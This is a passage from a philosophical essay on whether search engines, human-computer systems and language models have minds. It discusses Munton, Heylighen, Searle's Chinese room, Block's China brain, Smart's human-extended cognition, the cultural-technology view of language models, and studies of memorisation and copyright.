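If a user relies on a ranking instead of checking pages herself, we need some way to tell whether she is right to do so. In *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, Habgood-Coote considers whether a search engine could be a source of testimony, like a witness, or a device that filters pages for relevance. He takes the second idea from the philosopher Jessie Munton.

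Whether we call a search engine a witness or a filter matters for the question of whether it has a mind. A witness tells us that something is so, and on traditional accounts only someone with intentions can do that. Calling the engine a witness therefore comes close to saying it has a mind. A filter can work well or badly without having any intentions.

According to Munton, a person who types "how to cook eggs" is in effect asking where she can find information about how to cook eggs. A list of web pages is a sensible reply to that question, though it would be an odd one to give someone in the kitchen who asked how to cook an egg. The engine has to determine which question the query expresses and then put the most relevant pages first. A page is relevant if it rules out some possible answers to the question. For a vague query such as "eggs", a good list covers several questions the person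 might have.

Munton thinks a search engine should be judged by more than whether its users are satisfied. She discusses a search from 2011, when the scholar Safiya Noble was looking for things to do with her teenage nieces and typed "black girls". The top results were all sexualised. Munton argues that even if most people who typed those words wanted such pages, the results were poor by the standard of relevance, because they left out nearly everything else that someone might want to know about black girls. An engine that keeps returning such results also makes other information harder to find, and may in time affect what people associate with black girls.

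Noble's example bears on the relay argument because the engine did more than pass pages along. The words "black girls" don't specify what the searcher wants to know. Neither Noble nor the people who wrote the pages gave the words a sexual meaning in her search, so that interpretation came from the engine, presumably based on other users' habits.

Munton's approach also shows that we can criticise an engine without treating it as an agent. A bus network with no stops in the poorer half of a city is bad in that respect, whatever its planners intended. We can similarly fault a ranking for what it makes hard to reach. Whether anyone deserves blame for it is a separate question about the people who design, run and use the engine.

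### The global brain

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has made a much bolder claim, that the Web and its users are becoming a brain. *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996) compares society with an organism and its communication networks with nerves. The Web's pages and links resemble a memory in which one idea leads to another. Heylighen and Bollen proposed several steps for turning this metaphor into a design.

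In Heylighen and Bollen's proposal, the Web would first learn from its users. Links would grow stronger when many people followed them and weaker when few did, much as connections in the brain grow stronger between ideas that often occur together. If people often went from page A to B and then to C, the Web would try out a direct link from A to C. The researchers tested this on a small scale with a collection of words linked at random. As people chose which links to follow, the collection organised itself into a network of related meanings.

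Heylighen and Bollen's next step is for the Web to search by association. In their example, a man whose dog keeps licking the mirror types "dog", "licking" and "mirror", but nobody has written about that. The search then spreads to related ideas, from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching", and finds a page about animals that like to touch glass. Like this search, PageRank passes numbers along links and adds them up where they meet. But Heylighen and Bollen's search starts from the words of a particular question, whereas a page's PageRank is the same whatever the user has asked.

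In the last step, the Web would find rules that nobody had put into it. If most of the recorded dogs that licked mirrors also had a certain nervous disease, it could infer that mirror-licking was a symptom. The machine would clearly have gone beyond what its sources contained, though a person could get the same result by comparing two columns in a vet's records.

Heylighen later described global society as a living system, arguing that it is a network whose parts produce one another. In 2017, he added that the intelligence of the global brain is not located in any one person, organisation or computer. That alone does not make the network like a brain, because an ability can be spread over a network that is nothing like one. For example, no single person or computer has the ability to rank the Web, and no single customer keeps a queue's record of who came first.

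Heylighen and Bollen themselves raise some of the best objections. They concede that the Web of 1996 learned only through people, who added pages and links as they saw fit. They also concede that people are much less integrated in society than cells are in a body, as conflicts between people show, and that selfishness and competition may limit any closer union. Unlike the cells of a healthy body, website owners, some of whom cheat, compete for attention.

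A brain also controls the behaviour of one animal. If a dog is hungry and frightened, its brain determines whether the dog approaches the food or runs away. It is hard to say what would count as an action of the whole world. Two governments can use the same network to plan against each other, and nothing in the network decides between them. This counts against regarding the global brain as an agent, but not against the claim that the Web and its users do cognitive work together, as they plainly do when they rank pages.

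Building everything in the 1996 design would give us no more reason than before to think that the Web felt anything. Its stronger links, spreading searches and newly discovered rules are all ways of storing and finding information.

In 2006, Jaron Lanier argued on moral grounds that people who treat the Internet as an entity with something to say devalue those who wrote what is on it. His objection identifies a practical risk in the global brain metaphor, since a reader who credits an answer to "the Web" is less likely to ask who wrote it and how they knew. It does not show that the global brain doesn't exist, because a description can be true and still have bad effects.

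### When the engine writes the answer

PageRank was Google's first ranking method and is now one of many. In a larger change, search engines by late 2026 often write an answer as well as list pages. Google still finds and ranks pages, but a language model may then write a few sentences based on them, which appear at the top with links to some of the sources. Ranking still matters because it helps determine which pages the model can draw on.

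In Munton's terms, the engine used to tell people where they could find out how to cook eggs, and now it also tells them how to cook them. The term "relevance filter" describes the part that finds the pages well, but not the part that writes the sentences, whose output looks much more like a witness's statement.

This changes the relay argument's premise about selecting and passing on. Suppose one page advises cooling cooked rice within an hour, another says that frozen rice keeps for a month, and the engine writes, "Cool the rice within an hour and freeze it for up to a month." Each half has an author, but the sentence as a whole may have none. A defender of the argument could say that an engine returning a list of links added an order and left everyone's words alone, but could not say the same when the engine writes a sentence that appears on none of the pages.

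Unlike a ranking, a written answer can also be true or false. A reader may find it unhelpful that C ranks above A, but the order isn't a claim about rice. A sentence that combines two sources can be false even when both sources are right. If one page gives the time white rice keeps in the freezer and another gives the time brown rice keeps in the fridge, a sentence that carelessly combines them could lead people to keep brown rice in the fridge for months. Something like this happened to the two Munich publishers.

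The premise that the content came from people still holds in a weaker form, because people wrote the pages and most of the text the language model learned from. How far such a model goes beyond that text is a question about language models in general, whether they are used in search engines or chatbots.

A new sentence is poor evidence of a mind, even if the premise about passing on is false, because a crossed telephone line can also produce one. A language model is far more flexible than a telephone line, and anyone who thinks the model has a mind will have to argue from that flexibility.

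Generated answers may also affect the people in Heintz's system. He thought rankings could reflect quality partly because publishers want the readers that a high rank brings. If people get what they need from the generated answer, fewer will visit the pages behind it. The food scientist who wrote about rice then has less reason to write another page, and other people are less likely to find her work and link to it. The engine would still depend on both the pages and the links, because it cannot test for itself how long rice keeps.

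## Programs that use people as their parts

One evening in January 1956, Herbert Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students acted as the parts of a computer program. The program was the Logic Theorist, which Simon and Allen Newell had designed to prove theorems in symbolic logic. They used people because they did not yet have a computer to run it on.

### The Logic Theorist on index cards

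Simon and Newell wrote the program's rules in English on index cards. Other cards held what the program had to remember, such as the axioms of logic. Each person took one card and carried out its rule, or supplied its contents, whenever the routine one level up called for it. The group included children aged nine, eleven and thirteen. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (CRS, 2025) quotes Simon's recollection that the group proved the theorems.

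A short proof shows how little each person needed to know. One theorem of this kind is that if a statement implies its own negation, then the negation is true. In symbols, with → for "implies", ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", it is (p → ¬p) → ¬p. Three people could prove it like this:

1. One reads out an axiom, (p ∨ p) → p.
2. Another replaces every p with ¬p, which gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p.
3. A third has a card that allows "A → B" in place of "¬A ∨ B". Rewriting the part in brackets gives (p → ¬p) → ¬p.

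A nine-year-old could make either replacement without knowing what the symbols mean. Finding the right axiom and the right replacement is harder, but the program had rules for that search too.

Newell and Simon had done a lot of the reasoning beforehand, when they worked out the rules. But the rules only gave a method for finding proofs, and someone still had to carry out the search. The graduate students may have followed the logic, though the result would have been the same if they hadn't. The whole group therefore got from axioms to theorem together, much as the ship's team shared the work of finding a position.

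A plotter on the bridge could recognise a bad bearing because he had once taken bearings himself, but the family members following the index cards only had to know how to read and copy. When the Logic Theorist later ran on a computer, the machine therefore needed no substitute for the family's understanding.

In the recollection that CRS quotes, Simon compared his actors with the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*. He thought the boy deserved no more credit for his answers than the actors did for their proofs. Socrates asks the boy, who has never studied geometry, a series of questions until he sees how to draw a square with twice the area of another. The comparison is a little unfair to the boy, because he looks at the figure, makes mistakes and recognises them as mistakes, while following the cards required less of the actors.

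Newell and Simon described programs like theirs as "complex information processing". In their account, each process may be simple, and all the complexity comes from the pattern in which the processes operate. CRS points out that the parts of such a system can be machines, people or a mixture. This idea would have come naturally to Simon, who trained as a political scientist and whose first book was about administration.

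If the pattern is all that matters, however, the group in 1956 and the computer that replaced it have equally good claims to have reasoned and to have had a mind. Many people find it hard to believe that either had a mind.

### A nation organised like a brain

Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of the job it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state typically results from injury and makes a creature cry out and want the injury to stop. On this view, it doesn't matter whether brain cells, silicon chips or people with index cards do the job.

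In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1978) imagined a very large version of Simon's evening to test this view. Each of China's roughly one billion people gets a two-way radio and a simple rule for which signals to send in response to those they receive. The radios link them to one another and to an artificial body. For an hour, the signals follow the same pattern of causes and effects as the states of a human mind. In a common retelling, each person plays one brain cell.

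If the artificial hand touches a flame, the people with radios pass the right signals and the hand pulls back. Functionalism implies that the whole system is then in pain, even if none of the people are. Block thought there was good reason to doubt that the system had any mental states, and especially that it felt anything.

Block's case depends on an intuition, and intuitions about a billion people with radios may be unreliable. A creature that had only seen brain cells exchanging chemicals might find it just as hard to believe that a brain could feel pain. He replied that we know creatures with brains have experiences, because we are such creatures. We have no similar knowledge about nations with radios, so only the theory would give us a reason to think the nation was in pain.

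Block argued against defending functionalism with a rule that nothing with thinking parts can have a mind of its own. He imagined tiny intelligent beings who build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so that the ships behave exactly like ordinary matter. A person moves to a region made of this matter, eats the food there, and after some years has a body that consists entirely of crewed ships. It seems absurd that this change would stop her from thinking. So knowing that a system's parts think is not enough to tell whether the system itself does.

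### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle used a person inside a program for the opposite purpose. He was responding to work by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose program answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who hear this can answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it had information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the stories.

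In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He follows rules written in English to choose which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, using only their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he does understand.

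His argument runs:

1. A program says what to do with symbols according to their form alone.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow such a program and give perfect answers in Chinese.
3. That person would still not understand Chinese.
4. So following the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
5. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the person lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

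SIUE's *Searle*, a set of notes on one of Searle's later articles, gives a more general version of the argument. Programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is not enough to produce content, so no program is enough to produce a mind.

The argument applies to Simon's family too. A child could follow a card correctly without understanding the theorem, even if the card's rule was essential to the proof.

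The best-known objection, the systems reply, accepts that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system does. The system is made up of the man, the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* puts it, the thought experiment directs attention to the wrong agent. The man does the job of a computer's processor, and someone can think that a computer understands Chinese without thinking that its processor does.

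Searle answers that the man could memorise all the rules and symbols and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either.

The system's being part of him is not enough to support that conclusion, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a woman's heart beats seventy times a minute, but the woman does not. A defender of the systems reply can therefore say that the man now contains something that understands Chinese, even though he doesn't understand it himself.

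Searle expected this argument and replied that the supposed Chinese system in the man is nothing like the one that understands English. He says the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one meaningless squiggle follows another. But this describes what the man notices as he follows the rules, and the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese system as a whole knows about hamburgers.

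Searle makes the same complaint about his opponents, arguing that the only reason to think the system understands is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough was the original question. He adds that if everything that processes information understands, then so does his stomach, which processes information under some description. His opponents can reasonably answer that a stomach can't answer questions about whether a customer ate his hamburger. Searle would reply that the Chinese symbols are about hamburgers only for the people outside who read them, so their meaning is only derived.

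A critic who replied to Searle in The New York Review of Books accused him of making the system sound smaller than it is. Searle had found it implausible that a person and some "bits of paper" could together understand what the person did not. But the rules for answering any question in fluent Chinese would fill far more than a few sheets of paper, and a person working through them by hand might need years for one reply. Picturing a man shuffling paper makes it easy to feel that nothing there understands, and that feeling may come partly from leaving out most of the system. Still, a bigger system wouldn't necessarily understand, and Searle can insist that adding rules only adds form.

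Searle's example is therefore good evidence that a person can carry out a program without understanding what it produces. But neither the example nor the systems reply shows whether anything in the room understands. Settling that would take an independent account of what understanding requires.

No single cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle accepts this, so he can't object to the systems reply merely because none of the room's parts understands Chinese. He argues instead that brains have causal powers that programs don't. He imagines a man opening and closing the valves of a huge network of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to one in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes would reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity, much as Block's radios do, but Searle denies that the man and the pipes together would understand anything.

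Searle accepts that things other than human brains might have the right powers, including Martians made of different stuff and machines that people built, and he leaves it to science to find out. But he doesn't say what the powers are, beyond their ability to produce understanding and other mental states, so his view gives us no way to check whether a particular machine has them.

This also separates Searle from Dror and Harnad, who think a robot that could do everything a person does would almost certainly have a mind. Searle agrees that it would be irresistible at first to credit such a robot with a mind. But if he learned that a formal program produced its behaviour, he would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

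### A program that asks people about birds

In Simon's experiment and Searle's room, the people's own knowledge of the subject has no effect on the result. *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn et al., 2014) describes a program that uses what people can see in a photograph of a bird to identify it as one of 200 species. Most people can't recognise an Indigo Bunting, but they can tell whether a bird has a blue belly. Computers at the time had difficulty picking out such features but could easily store the typical features of all 200 species.

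The program first analyses the photograph and gives each species a probability. It then puts a question to the user, such as the colour of the tail, or asks for a click on the beak. The probabilities change with each answer:

new probability of a species = old probability × chance of this answer for that species ÷ the sum of these products over all species

The program takes the chances from answers that paid online workers gave about thousands of other photographs. Suppose, with invented figures and only three species, that the user says the bird's belly is blue:

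| Species | Old probability | Chance of "yes" | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo Bunting | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Blue Jay | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Blue Grosbeak | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The Blue Jay has become unlikely, but the program keeps it as a candidate because the user may be wrong. If people always gave the textbook answer, about eight yes-or-no questions would be enough to pick out one species from 200, since eight questions can distinguish 256 possibilities. But when Branson and colleagues treated real people's answers as certain, accuracy levelled off at around 20 per cent. People disagree about whether a feather is brown or buff, and one unexpected answer would eliminate the right bird for good.

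To choose a question, the program calculates how uncertain it still is, using the entropy of the probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each species and Σ means adding up over all of them. In the example, H is about 1.52 bits before the question about the belly. Averaged over the two possible answers, it would be about 1.05 afterwards, so the question is worth 0.47 bits. The program divides this by the time people usually take to answer and picks the question with the best rate. In simulations with recorded answers, this brought the average time needed down to 20.5 seconds, compared with 42.3 seconds for questions chosen at random.

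Computer vision saved even more of people's time. Without it, the simulated users needed 76.7 seconds. *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop*, which describes an earlier version of the program, measured the saving in questions. According to slides from Georgia Tech, the average was 11.11 questions per bird without computer vision and 6.43 with it. In 2014, Branson and colleagues gave no average for birds, but most of their searches ended within a few questions.

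The simulations assumed that people would always recognise the right species when the program put it at the top of its list. Real users don't, so Branson and colleagues also asked 27 people to identify ten birds each. The computer vision in that trial was an earlier version, which they later improved:

| Who or what identified the birds | Accuracy | Average time per bird |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier computer vision alone | 30% | – |
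| 20 beginners using the program | 54% | 73.7 seconds |
| 3 expert birders using the program | 93% | 31.9 seconds |
| Improved computer vision alone | about 56% | – |

The beginners and the earlier computer vision system did much better together than the system did alone. Branson and colleagues didn't measure how well beginners did without help, but someone who has never heard of a Pied-billed Grebe is unlikely to name one. This is good evidence that the combination did cognitive work that neither part could do on its own.

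The program with improved vision did about as well by itself as beginners had done with the older version. Nobody repeated the trial with real users and the improved program, so the figures don't show that beginners still helped. The simulations suggest that people's answers would have made it more accurate, but only if users could tell when it had found the right bird.

The program also added to what the user said. A user who had never heard of an Indigo Bunting could answer that the belly was blue and the beak was cone-shaped, and learn that the bird was probably one. People had supplied the photographs, the species names and the earlier answers, but the judgement about this photograph was new.

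### Smart's proposal

Paul Smart regards the bird program as a real example of human-extended machine cognition, his term for a machine's cognitive process that has people among its working parts. Smart, in *Human-Extended Machine Cognition*, turns the extended mind thesis round by starting with the machine and asking whether the person is part of its thinking. He sets three conditions:

1. The process is cognitive.
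2. People and technology carry it out together.
3. The technology has the main role in controlling and coordinating it.

To test the requirement that the process be cognitive, Smart adapts the parity principle and asks whether we would call the same process cognitive if it happened in a person's head. Identifying birds passes this test, because a birdwatcher who names a species from a photograph has recognised it. The test uses "cognitive" in the wide sense, and passing it leaves open whether the program or the whole system understands anything.

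Smart defends the idea that people can be parts of the process by imagining a person who takes over one of a computer's subroutines, working at the same speed and giving the same results. If a backup processor had done the job, everyone would count it as part of the system, and Smart sees no reason to treat the person differently. He makes a similar argument about Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sort pictures of galaxies by shape. If software took over the sorting, it would be part of the machinery that does the task, so Smart infers that the volunteers were already part of it.

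However, things can do the same job without being parts of the same thinker. A doctor asks a patient where it hurts, then whether the pain gets worse after meals, choosing each question based on the last answer. The patient supplies information that a scanner might have supplied, but we would not normally say that the patient has become part of the doctor's mind. The conversation fits Smart's conditions about as well as the bird program does, except that the questioner is a person. Smart could accept that the doctor's thinking extends into the patient, since some philosophers think that one person's mind can extend into another's. Anyone who finds that implausible has the same reason to say that the bird program consults people without including them as parts.

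Smart draws a similar line elsewhere. He thinks the people whose links feed PageRank are not parts of Google's machinery and are better described as reshaping the problem it has to solve. One difference is that the links already exist when the calculation starts, while the bird program gets its answers during the calculation and uses each one to choose the next question.

The condition about control is meant to settle whose cognition is extended. Without it, the bird program might count as just a tool that helps its user. Smart points out that the program needs no help with an easy photograph. With a very difficult one, it may depend entirely on people's answers, but it still chooses the questions. He concludes that the program meets all three conditions and deserves most of the credit or blame for the results.

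Branson and colleagues' own account makes this less clear. In their app, a user photographs a bird to find out what it is. The program offers questions and shows pictures of the ten most likely species, and she can click on a picture at any time. She then compares more photographs and decides whether to accept that species. Branson and colleagues report that beginners often stopped too early or chose the wrong one of several similar sparrows, and they name this as a main reason for beginners' mistakes. Those errors can't be mostly the program's fault. The user chose the goal and the final answer, and the program controlled the steps in between.

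A satnav works in a similar way. It bases each instruction on where the driver has gone, but the driver chooses the destination and can ignore the instructions. This kind of control is not enough for agency, because someone else sets the goal.

Other arrangements fit Smart's condition better. Suppose a research group gives a program a million unlabelled photographs and lets it send questions to paid strangers. The strangers never see the results and don't care which species the photographs show, and the program records the most likely answer without anyone's approval. It would then be more natural to describe the people as parts of a machine's process, although the research group would still have chosen the task.

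Smart also imagines a system in which people have an even smaller role. In a real project called Clickworkers, volunteers marked craters on pictures of Mars. In Smart's version, they would watch five pictures a second while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brains' responses, and a computer would combine many people's recordings with its own analysis. Nobody would have to report a crater, or perhaps even form an opinion about one.

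Adams and Aizawa object that machines have only derived meaning, and Smart suggests that including people might help with this. If a cognitive process needs only some parts with original meaning, people's brains can be those parts. But the person in Searle's room already has thoughts with original meaning, and his understanding of the English rules doesn't make him or the room understand the Chinese answers. Likewise, the user of the bird program understands the question about the belly and the word "blue", but that doesn't make her or the program understand what an Indigo Bunting is.

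By November 2015, a program could identify the same 200 bird species without asking people any questions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) reports an accuracy of 92.3 per cent, close to that of human experts. The program had learned from pictures from the web, many of them wrongly labelled, and used none of the labels that workers had made for the bird collection. It still relied on people, who had earlier put pictures and words online for their own reasons.

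## Language models and the claim that they only pass on human writing

Language models learn from text that people wrote, much as the 2015 bird program learned from people's pictures. Some researchers conclude that these models have no minds of their own and are a way to access what other people know. Their argument is better than the relay argument because they accept that a model does more than select and forward sentences.

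### Models as cultural technologies

A cultural technology changes how people pass on what they know, as writing and print did. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) classes large models among these inventions and also compares them with markets and bureaucracies, which let millions of people coordinate without knowing one another. In the paper's example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters the model learned from, and with the workers who rated its answers during training.

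Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who co-wrote that article, defended the view on his blog in April 2025. Library card catalogues also put readers in touch with other people's minds, and he thinks worrying that language models will become uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

Shalizi argues from statistics. Training makes a model reproduce the distribution of human-written text, meaning how often people followed one string of words with another. A prompt narrows that distribution to the text likely to come next, and the answer is a sample from it. The machine therefore stands between the user and the people who wrote the documents. Researchers who have the model and its training text can estimate which documents contributed most to a particular answer.

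In May 2026, Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell restated the view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a language model a "coarse-graining" of text, a simplified representation that keeps some features of a thing and discards the rest. One of their examples is the grading of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago. Grades let buyers trade without inspecting every load, but they hid differences within a grade. Grain elevator owners could mix just enough good grain into a poor load to raise its grade, and farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

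A catalogue only helps a reader find documents. Farrell and colleagues say that language models "do not merely summarize" what people wrote but can also reorganise it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. So the cultural technology view doesn't need the premise that a machine only selects and passes on human content. One can accept that a model produces new sentences, as a market produces new prices, and still deny that the model has a mind.

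Farrell and colleagues argue that language models lack the ability of people and other animals to perceive a changing world and act on it. They say models also lack people's ability to revise their picture of the world as evidence comes in and to set themselves new goals. Farrell (2025) explains this view in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* by pointing out that people learn by trying things out as well as by imitating others. A child can drop a cup to see whether it breaks, but a language model has only what people have written about cups.

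Farrell and colleagues concede that a machine could in principle do what people do, since brains do. They mention robots as an attempt at this, although in March 2025 they thought all such systems were far from human abilities. Their argument therefore concerns one kind of machine and gives no reason to think that machines in general can't be agents.

### From frequencies to answers

A language model gives every possible next word a probability that depends on the words before it. (Most models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

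P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

During training, the model pays a penalty of −log₂ P for each word that really came next, where P is the probability it had given that word. Suppose that in the training text, people follow "Can I freeze cooked" with "rice" three times in four and with "pasta" otherwise. The average penalty depends on how likely the model thinks "rice" is:

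| Probability given to "rice" | Average penalty in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 |

The training penalty is lowest when the model's probability for a word matches how often people wrote it. Training on text therefore pushes a model towards the word frequencies in human writing, whether or not what people wrote is true.

Most prompts are new, so the model can't look up what came next. Perhaps nobody has asked whether cooked freekeh freezes well, but a model can treat freekeh as similar to rice and barley and give a sensible answer. Shalizi calls this smoothing. He points out that it also makes the model ignore some differences between cases, and these may matter to someone who asks an unusual question.

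Shalizi applies the same reasoning to prompts that tell a model to be an agent. Such a prompt makes the model produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, which is different from making it an agent. This is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's description of itself as evidence. If a model produces the sentence "I am afraid of the dark," that may be only because people often write such things.

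### How much a model can copy

Models do store some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training small ones on rows of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Random rows have no pattern, so a model can predict one only if it has stored it. Specifying one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so each row contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

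Morris and colleagues then worked out how many bits it would take to write down each row with the model's help:

bits memorised = bits needed without the model − bits needed with it

If the model predicts every token in a row with certainty, no more information is needed to reconstruct the row, and the model has memorised all 704 bits. As Morris and colleagues added more rows, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 35,700 rows. In general, models memorised about 3.6 bits per parameter.

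For a model with 8 billion parameters, this would give

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that learned from 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. That is less than four bits per token, which makes sense only if the text is compressed. Uncompressed, it would fill tens of terabytes. The model has room for only about one part in 2,000 of even the compressed text, or one bit for every 520 tokens.

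The figure of 3.6 gigabytes is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the nonsense test had only 20 million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that other models stored about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test, but cautions that this may be less than the most they could store. Morris and colleagues give the same caution about their own figure in one place but call it an upper bound in another.

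The main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 32 gigabytes, which is far too small to hold 7 terabytes of compressed text. The model can hold copies of at most a small part of its training text, so it can't produce most of its answers by repeating stored passages.

But this doesn't show that the model understands anything. A physicist can replace a thousand measurements of falling balls with one short formula, but the formula doesn't understand gravity. Farrell and colleagues compare models with JPEGs, image files that save space by discarding detail, and a JPEG doesn't understand the picture it stores.

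Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. Once there was too much text to memorise, the models got better at predicting passages they had never seen. This may be because a model with no room to store each passage separately has to rely on what the passages have in common.

When the training text was large enough and had no duplicates, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. So when a model produces a sentence that somebody once wrote, it may not be copying. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰, which it might have memorised or worked out.

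### Books and lyrics inside models

A limit on the total does little to restrict how much of any one book a model can memorize. A novel of 80,000 words takes up about half a megabyte, so even 3.6 gigabytes would hold thousands of novels. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked in 14 models for 200 books from a pirated collection that several developers had used for training.

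Cooper and colleagues took 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely a model was to continue with exactly the next 50. They then moved ten characters along and did it again, until they reached the end. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This may seem low, but 50 tokens in a row is a demanding test. A model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would get all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts:

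0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost completely. It could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the first few words of the first chapter. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues later recovered almost all of the same novel from a commercial model (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026), although most of their experiments recovered a tenth of a book or less.

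The relay argument is correct when a model recites *Harry Potter*, because J. K. Rowling wrote the words and the model only passes them on. In the copyright disputes, authors call the models giant copying machines, while companies say that they contain only statistical correlations. Cooper and colleagues criticise both sides for treating all of a model's output alike, when each description is right about some passages and wrong about others.

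In November 2025, courts in Germany and England ruled on whether a model can itself be an illegal copy. In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the lyrics a model outputs and the memorised text inside it can be infringing copies. The case was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026.

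In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, and the judge later allowed it to appeal the ruling on infringing copies.

These rulings are factually compatible, since one model can memorise lyrics that appear all over the Web while another keeps no copy of a particular photograph. Neither ruling settles whether a model has a mind, since something that repeats people's words may still have one, as a parrot presumably does.

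### New sentences and new names

One can ask where a model's words get their meaning, as well as where the words came from. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin by defending the cultural technology view. If a model is not an agent, its words can have only derived meaning, as the words on a photocopy do. This view has difficulty explaining the meaning of sentences that nobody has written before, because the model has no original to copy.

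Lederman and Mahowald answer with a very simple program. It takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its texts, so it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false and may be new, but it has a meaning because people supplied both the words and the sentence structure. A program that picked every word at random might produce the same sentence, but Lederman and Mahowald think it would then mean no more than ripples in sand that happened to look like writing.

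They think a language model resembles the name-swapping program. It learned from intelligible text and produces intelligible text, and if it had learned from gibberish, it would presumably produce gibberish. So a sentence can be new and still get all its meaning from people. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks new sentences are enough to refute the cultural technology view.

Names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical person, invent a new name for them and then state facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, belonged to the committee behind the Reign of Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is clearly Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't refer to him because of earlier uses.

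Lederman and Mahowald also imagine a model that draws a new picture with typed characters, names its parts and then discusses them. In that case, even the things named would be new. They expected models to be able to do this but did not test it thoroughly.

Perhaps the new name gets its meaning from the people who built the model. A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, because its makers meant its readings to stand for temperatures. Lederman and Mahowald reply that two teams could build the same model, one to chat with people and the other only to score sentences. It would be odd if only the first team's model wrote meaningful text.

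The name might instead get its meaning from the user, who asked for it. Lederman and Mahowald imagine that the model receives the same request by chance, without anyone having written it. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.

A defender of the claim can reasonably disagree with Lederman and Mahowald. When a licensing office's computer gives a new car a number nobody has used before, the number refers to that car because the office has a rule for assigning numbers. A user who asks for a new name for a historical figure sets up a similar rule. If the request came about by chance, the defender could say that the answer only seems to refer to somebody, like the writing in the sand. Lederman and Mahowald's argument depends on rejecting this reply, and they offer little beyond their own judgement about the case.

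Lederman and Mahowald prefer to explain the new names by saying that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to mean Robespierre. According to the philosophical theory of interpretationism, a thing has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. If we suppose that the model has this intention, we can predict how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. They conclude only that anyone who takes interpretationism seriously should regard such cases as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions.

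People may be drawn to such explanations too easily. Farrell cites the anthropologist Scott Atran's idea that the human mind has a mechanism for detecting agents, which also responds to faces in clouds and to cars and computers. But the mechanism detects real people too, so its mistakes don't show that a model has no intentions. Interpretationists can ask whether an explanation keeps predicting correctly.

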